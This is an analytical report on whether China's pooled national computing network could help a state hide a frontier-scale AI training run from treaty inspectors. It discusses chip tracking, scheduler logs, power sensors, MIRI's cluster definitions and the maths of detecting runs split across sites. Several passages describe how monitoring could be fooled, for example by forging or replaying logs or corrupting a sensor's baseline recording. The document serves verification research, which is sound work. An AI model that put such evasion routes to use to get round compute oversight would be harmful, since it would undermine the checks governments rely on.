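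Huawei's campus at Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, which provide about 194 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors verified 95% of them, 9.7 million would remain. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is slightly more than LongCat 2.0 required but only 1.4% of the reference run. Verifying 95% would therefore be enough for inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but not for a limit of 10^24.

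Small amounts of unexplained computing are more of a concern if they can be pooled across sites. If 5% of capacity were unexplained at every site in China, the total would be about 124,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough to finish the reference run in about eight months, if a developer could get so many scattered chips to work on one model. Inspectors would therefore have to compare registers from different sites instead of passing each site separately.

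Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the rest:

| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for inspectors to check | Inspectors may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
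| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that the declared work adds up | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | Other countries can't easily check it |

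The three technical layers aren't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that controls the employees' careers and passports.

### Why track chips rather than search for buildings?

Compute accounting works only if inspectors know about all the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor, whereas data centres can be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training let several work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of,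 say, 5,000 chips might complete a large run together. The reference run would need about 59 such groups if each chip matched an H100, and none would need an especially large building.

Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes the chips. A more advanced method would locate each chip by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip must be close to the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

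In China, the hardest part would be the first count of chips, because it would have to include smuggled chips as well as Huawei's production. An agreement would probably have to include some kind of amnesty for the owners of smuggled chips, which would be awkward for an American government that had spent years trying to stop the smuggling.

### What could the network's own logs add?

China is already building some of the records that compute accounting needs. Inspectors could use its dispatch platforms to see which customer used which chips, and when. A log covering several sites would be especially useful because it could reveal, for example, that one customer had reserved thousands of chips at Horinger and Ulanqab for the same three months. Even Xiamen's detailed format would need an extra field to record which program was running.

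However, the logs would not cover any chip that isn't yet connected to a platform. The Chinese government could also alter a log or leave a job out, because it oversees the platforms and controls some of the largest operators. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could also invent readings from the chips, or replay old readings from permitted work while the chips did something else.

An independent sensor would make false entries harder to sustain. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one on a single H200. He recorded the chip's electric current while it did permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. The software needed no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

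The method depends heavily on the first recording. When the recording left out a type of permitted work, the software usually raised constant alarms, so inspectors would at least know something was wrong. But if the operator had secretly trained a model during the recording, the software could later miss hidden training and give no sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the system by running a known training job, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption. Inspectors would therefore need to control the conditions of the first recording as well as the sensor.

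The logs would be much more useful with independent checks, because a false entry would have to match the power meter readings, the re-run jobs, the customer's records and the staff's answers in interviews.

### When do linked sites count as one?

A treaty limiting large clusters would have to define a cluster, and a national network makes that difficult. The most detailed public attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the reference run, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone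 with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if their owners have "networked [them] to perform workloads together", whatever the speed of the link. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary business.

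China's largest AI sites would need monitoring under this agreement even without the rule on links, because each has far more than 16 H100-equivalents. The rule matters more for small sites. For example, if one of the smaller nodes in China Mobile's Hubei system had only a handful of accelerators, it might not need to be registered on its own, but it would if the scheduler assigned it work jointly with the other nodes.

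The speed limit would cover China Telecom's 3.2 Tbit/s trial, and probably sites exchanging updates over the roughly 50 Gbit/s that CENI's protected channel offers. It would miss some low-communication training, which needed only 0.84 Gbit/s in Google's simulation of eight data centres. The clause about working together would cover this in principle, but inspectors would have to prove that two sites were cooperating. MIRI has since added a requirement to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on small unregistered clusters.

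Read literally, the clause about working together could make much of China's national network a single cluster, because the network's purpose is to share work between sites. It would be odd to count two data centres as one cluster merely because they had joined the same marketplace. A workable treaty would probably have to distinguish between sites that can receive jobs from the network and sites that are working together on the same job. The obvious evidence would be the scheduler's logs, which would again need independent checks.

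MIRI thinks a distributed run is highly unlikely to stay secret under its proposed agreement. It assumes the run would use tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians who might reveal the run. The argument is weaker for a state-backed run at two or three large data centres, where far fewer people would need to know about it.

### Where US–China talks stand

The two governments are talking about AI, but nothing they have published from the September talks proposes verification. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials held a first AI dialogue in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. During the visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries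 could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. The visit did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The quoted passages are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese one to AI. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold another meeting in or by November. Neither passage mentions limits on training, declarations of data centres or inspections.

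On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a US-China dialogue on AI had begun. If American officials saw something worrying at a site like Horinger, the incident channel could give them someone to ask, but they would still have no agreed way to check the answer.

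## Does pooling make a large training run easier to hide?

Pooling probably wouldn't make a run the size of the reference run easier to hide. It would spread the work over data centres that foreigners already know about, so Beijing could plausibly deny what any one of them was doing. But it would involve more owners, engineers and records than a run on one company's machines, and any of these could expose it. The network would be better cover for work that needs little coordination, such as generating text for reinforcement learning. Small runs fit in a single building, so they don't need the network.

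### Three ways to do the reference run in secret

A developer with state backing could use one private company's fleet, build a secret site, or spread the run across the pooled network. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the chips would need the same IT power in each case:

293,000 × 170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 615 MW

| | One company's fleet | Purpose-built secret site | Pooled network |
|---|---|---|---|
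| Visible construction | None beyond the company's normal building | A campus with over three times Horinger's capacity | None |
| Power | Mostly at a few known campuses | All at one new place | Spread over dozens of sites that already draw it |
| Efficiency | High, with one owner and few types of chip | Highest | Unknown beyond a few sites, probably lowest |
| People who would know | Probably hundreds | Thousands know of the site, fewer know its purpose | Probably the most, and at many employers |
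| Deniability | Strong, because the company trains models anyway | Weak once someone finds the site | Strong at each site, weaker for the run as a whole |

The entries for people are rough guesses, since nobody has published a count for a frontier run in China.

The company fleet looks like the best of the three for secrecy. Huawei's campuses at Horinger and Wuhu together probably have at least 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the reference run in about six months. Huawei could say it was testing its own chips, and most of the people involved would already work for it. The main difficulty is commercial, because Huawei would have to stop most of its other work at those sites.

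A secret site would be the easiest place to train a model, but it would also be the hardest option to hide. Satellites recorded each of Horinger's buildings as it went up. Open-source researchers also discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021 (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*), although silos are easier to recognise than data centres and China may not have tried very hard to hide them. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a secret one. However, they expect that even inspectors would struggle to find a site that had strong security and was underwater or otherwise hidden.

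Using the pooled network would avoid new construction, but it would require training one model across dozens of data centres, which nobody has publicly done with a large model.

### A few large sites or many small ones

Dividing the run makes each site less conspicuous, but it gives observers more sites to find.

| IT power per site | Sites needed | H100-equivalents per site | What shows from outside |
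|---|---|---|---|
| 615 MW | 1 | 293,000 | A giant campus with rows of cooling equipment |
| 205 MW | 3 | 98,000 | Campuses like Horinger or Ulanqab |
| 10 MW | 62 | 4,800 | Large cooling towers on a small building |
| 1 MW | 615 | 480 | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 0.1 MW | 6,150 | 48 | Almost nothing |

The smallest sites wouldn't work for the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier. The model and its training records fill the memory of about 200 H100s, so a site with 48 couldn't hold a full copy.

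Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering what each site is doing, independently of the others. With three sites, they have a 14% chance of discovering at least one. With 62, the chance is:

1 − 0.95^62 ≈ 96%

For the 62 small sites together to be as safe as the three large ones, each would need a discovery risk of about 0.25%, a twentieth of the risk at each large site. Small sites may well be harder to discover, but it's far from clear that they are twenty times harder.

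In practice, the sites' risks of detection would not be independent. The same cover story might work everywhere, or one stolen schedule might expose every site. Finding one of the 62 sites also would not necessarily reveal the training run, because the observer would have seen less than 2% of the chips, in a building whose owner could call it an ordinary data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably left out many in China. SemiAnalysis has since counted more than 1,000 Chinese facilities of all sizes. If 62 of 1,000 were used for a run, inspectors visiting 46 at random would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. If only three were used, inspectors would have to visit about 630 for the same chance, though in practice they would start with the largest. Splitting a run among many small sites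 is therefore a poor choice for a country that admits inspectors. China admits none, so at present the added risk of discovery from using more sites comes only from leaks and spying.

Parshall finds a similar trade-off in the United States. He counts an industrial site as a possible host only if it uses more than five times as much power as the chips inside it. A 10 MW group would need a site that uses more than 50 MW, and far fewer sites qualify than for a 16-chip group.

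### What would pooling add?

Ordinary work could help hide a secret training run in a private company's fleet, just as it could in a national pool. A data centre that already runs hot day and night would look much the same from space if some of its chips switched to a secret job. The argument for pooling as cover usually starts here, but a company can mix work this way without a national platform. ByteDance, for example, can serve chatbot users and train models on the machines it rents.

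Pooling helps hide a training run by avoiding the need to build a conspicuous new site. The advantage is limited because most of the country's AI computing is in the eight hubs, so foreign analysts can start their search with ten named clusters. This concentration makes it harder to hide a site, but it does little to help analysts detect a secret training run at a known one.

The platforms could also help officials find spare chips, but few good ones were available in 2026. For 100 days, the reference run would need about a fifth of the AI computing that the Pengcheng platform monitored in July. Even if a tenth of that computing was idle, it would cover only half of what the run needs, and the rest would have to come from paying customers. Incompatible chips would make the shortage worse.

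Customers who lost their machines would complain, and rents would probably rise. But rents for H100 servers around Beijing reportedly rose by almost half between June and November without any known secret run, so an outside analyst who noticed another jump would most likely blame the shortage.

Beijing could also leave a secret job out of published statistics, and a state carrier would be unlikely to contradict it. It could do this for any of the three routes, but it would have more to suppress in a pooled network. If all 62 sites reported hourly, as Xiamen asks its data centres to do, a 100-day run would produce about 149,000 entries. The local staff who normally send these entries would have to cooperate in leaving them out, and someone would also have to mark hundreds of thousands of chips as unavailable in the schedulers.

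The closest published argument that splitting a run helps to hide it concerns foreign cloud companies. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, warns that foreign actors can spread frontier training over several clusters to obscure how much computing they use. This works because each cloud company sees only its own part of the run, and cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' work. China's network, by contrast, is meant to bring together records from many owners, so it would hinder a Chinese company trying to hide a run from Beijing.

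If Beijing itself were hiding the run, the central Pengcheng platform would be a risk. A foreign intelligence agency that got into it could learn more than from years of satellite images. It might see one customer using chips at dozens of sites at once, the pattern that splitting the run was supposed to hide. The platform is an obvious target, but there is no public evidence that any agency has such access.

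Tan also points out a change unrelated to pooling. US law lets American agencies collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so the agencies may have been able to see Chinese developers' work on chips rented from those providers. They are likely to lose much of that access now that the United States has closed the overseas rental loophole.

### The supercomputers China left off the list

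China has kept large computers out of public view before. The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November by their speed on a standard problem in 64-bit arithmetic, but owners choose whether to submit their machines.

DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* cites an HPCwire report that Chinese centres provisionally submitted two systems to the Top500 list in 2019 and withdrew them before publication. The systems ran at about 260 and 315 PFLOPS, so either would have taken first place.

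In March 2021, two larger Chinese supercomputers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became the first known machines to pass 1 EFLOPS in tests, a speed engineers call "exascale". Neither appeared on that year's lists. The Next Platform, a trade publication, heard about the results in April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who was unhappy that the engineers would get no recognition abroad. It published confirmation in late October, seven months after the tests. In November, David Kahaner, who runs a programme that tracks Asian technology, told a conference that the machines had reached 1.05 and 1.3 EFLOPS, and described a third planned for Shenzhen.

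Chinese researchers supplied much of the remaining detail themselves. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) described a simulation of a quantum circuit on the new Sunway machine. Ma, He and colleagues, in *BaGuaLu*, then reported using the entire machine, with more than 37 million processor cores, to train AI models with up to 14.5 trillion parameters. They gave its speed in training but not a full specification. Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, an online reference page, lists each processor as having 390 cores and a peak speed of 55.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second. From these figures, anyone can estimate the machine's total speed:

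37 × 10^6 ÷ 390 × 55.3 × 10^12 ≈ 5.2 EFLOPS

That is equivalent to about 5,300 H100s, less than 2% of what the reference run needs. The machine had never appeared in the ranking, but outsiders could estimate its size and knew that it had trained AI models.

China seems to have kept the machines secret for fear of American sanctions. Washington restricted the centres and suppliers behind both exascale machines in April 2021, a month after the tests. At a supercomputing conference in 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide matching Chinese entries in the ranking with institutions that the United States had blacklisted (Lockwood, 2026, *ISC'26 recap*). Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit (Tom's Hardware, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*).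 A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*).

More than two years after the first tests, the secrecy still left Dongarra, one of the best-connected people in the field, unsure how many exascale machines China had. After visiting Beijing in 2023, he said that three might already be running, according to Ling in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*.

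China has since partly resumed submitting. A machine in Shenzhen called LineShine entered the ranking in first place in June 2026, with a speed of 2.198 EFLOPS and a power draw of 42.2 MW, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Dongarra (2026) says in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that work on the hardware began in 2023. He describes the machine in detail but does not say who made its processors or by what process. Research papers had revealed its basic design a few months before the ranking did. Lockwood heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission to submit the results.

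LineShine kept first place in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counted 18 Chinese systems on the list, down from 30 in June (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) and 173 in 2022 (The Independent). OceanLight and Tianhe-3 have never appeared on the list.

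This precedent should mostly discourage anyone planning a secret training run. A foreign journalist heard about two prized machines within about a month, partly because someone who knew about them wanted the engineers to get credit. But the public didn't find out for seven months, and a 100-day run that began with the March tests would have ended in June, before the news was public.

The secrecy was also half-hearted, since the authorities withheld benchmark scores but let researchers submit papers about the machines for an international prize. A military programme would presumably be stricter, and any machine that China hid successfully would be missing from this history. Absence from the ranking isn't suspicious in itself. Most large American cloud companies don't submit their AI systems either, according to The Express Tribune (2026). It quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University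 of California, as saying that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they did.

### Who thinks China could hide a run?

The best-known argument that China could hide a large training run relies on gathering the chips in one place rather than spreading them out. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, suggested on a podcast in October 2024 that Xi Jinping could centralise the country's computing and hide it in a factory that already draws power for making steel. A steelworks might explain the power lines, but foreign analysts who track Huawei's output and the smuggling trade would have a chance of noticing that several hundred thousand chips were missing.

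*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a post by bedwards, makes a more speculative version of the argument. Citing Financial Times reporting, it proposes a roughly 1,500-acre military complex in south-west Beijing as a possible site. It argues that the complex has signs of underground construction and that its official purpose would justify heavy security. These points concern the opportunity to hide a program, and the post gives no evidence that the complex contains AI chips. Foreign intelligence agencies also already have strong reasons to watch such a place closely.

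Among researchers who study verification, Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to saying that concealment is feasible, because they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, an agreement would cover only the computing that countries chose to show. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few big data centres if nothing forbids them. If a ban were in place, they expect cheaters to train covertly and perhaps spread the work across many sites. Pooling would therefore matter more under an agreement than it does now.

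MIRI is the most confident on the other side, since it expects a secret distributed run under its proposed treaty to leak. Parshall is also fairly optimistic about detection, but he excludes data centres from his count of possible hosts because he assumes a treaty would already require countries to declare them. His results therefore don't apply directly to a secret job inside China's network.

Parshall also gives a rule for deterrence, under which a rational developer cheats only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escaping times the gain. If the chance of being caught is 95%, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. No agreement currently punishes secret runs, so better detection would do little to deter them.

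Nobody seems to have published a study of whether this network could hide a training run. Hanso describes how the network developed, and Strider and SCSP map data centres and their owners, but both focus mainly on China's capacity and who benefits from it. Assessing whether pooling makes a run easier to hide therefore requires combining their work with general research on verification.

### Smaller runs

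Below the size of the reference run, pooling quickly becomes irrelevant. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents could do a good deal by themselves:

| Size of run | H100-equivalents for 100 days | IT power | Time at Horinger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 293,000 | 615 MW | About a year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,300 | 62 MW | 36 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,930 | 6 MW | Under 4 days |
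| 10^24 FLOP | 293 | 0.6 MW | About 9 hours |

The relevant row depends on what governments want to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed size. Two of those four set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25, and MIRI's at 10^24. A developer could exceed the lowest limit in less than a day using only Horinger's largest finished building. The limits may also have to fall as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability.

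*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes were. Data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. The paper suggests that agencies could use financial intelligence to look for chip rentals. A small secret project would then have another reason to avoid the pooled network, since renting chips leaves payment records that using its own wouldn't.

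Pooling could be useful mainly for runs too large for any single campus, and that limit is rising. Epoch AI expects the Ulanqab campus to be able to do the reference run alone by late 2027. It also cites one report that Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, though that plan is unconfirmed. But if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a leading developer in late 2027 might want about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. Campuses would have to grow just as fast to make pooling unnecessary.

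### Reinforcement learning

The network could best hide reinforcement learning, because distant sites can generate text without fast links to one another. If generating text made up 80% of the reference run's computation, the chips that needed fast links would use only about 123 MW and would fit inside Horinger. The developer could spread the other 234,000 H100-equivalents over about 50 sites of 10 MW each, where from outside they would look as if they were answering users' questions.

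But a developer trying to protect a secret model would have to send a copy to each of those 50 sites and keep replacing it during training. A foreign agency could then steal a copy by breaking into just one site, and would learn far more from it than from a satellite image.

### Warning within weeks

Most of the available evidence arrives too late or at the wrong stage for an observer who needs to know about a run within weeks. Satellite images can show a year in advance that someone is building a campus, but not that a secret job has just started there. Public confirmation of China's exascale machines took seven months. Parshall's inspections are designed to find a covert operation within two years, partly because computing done in secret loses value over time.

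Random inspections can still catch a shorter run, because it needs more sites. In Parshall's American example, a developer hides about 130 groups of 16 chips for two years. Finishing the same run in 100 days would take about 950 groups. Inspectors working at the same rate would visit far fewer sites than over two years, but would still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one group. They would have only about a 50% chance of finding one by the time a quarter of the run was complete.

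Without inspections, early warning would depend mostly on an informant or an intercepted message. Pooling might make either more likely, because before the run began someone would have to negotiate with the chips' owners, move customers and test links between sites, and each step would involve people outside the project. A company using its own chips could skip most of this, so foreign governments might get less warning of a run at Huawei or ByteDance than of one across the national network.
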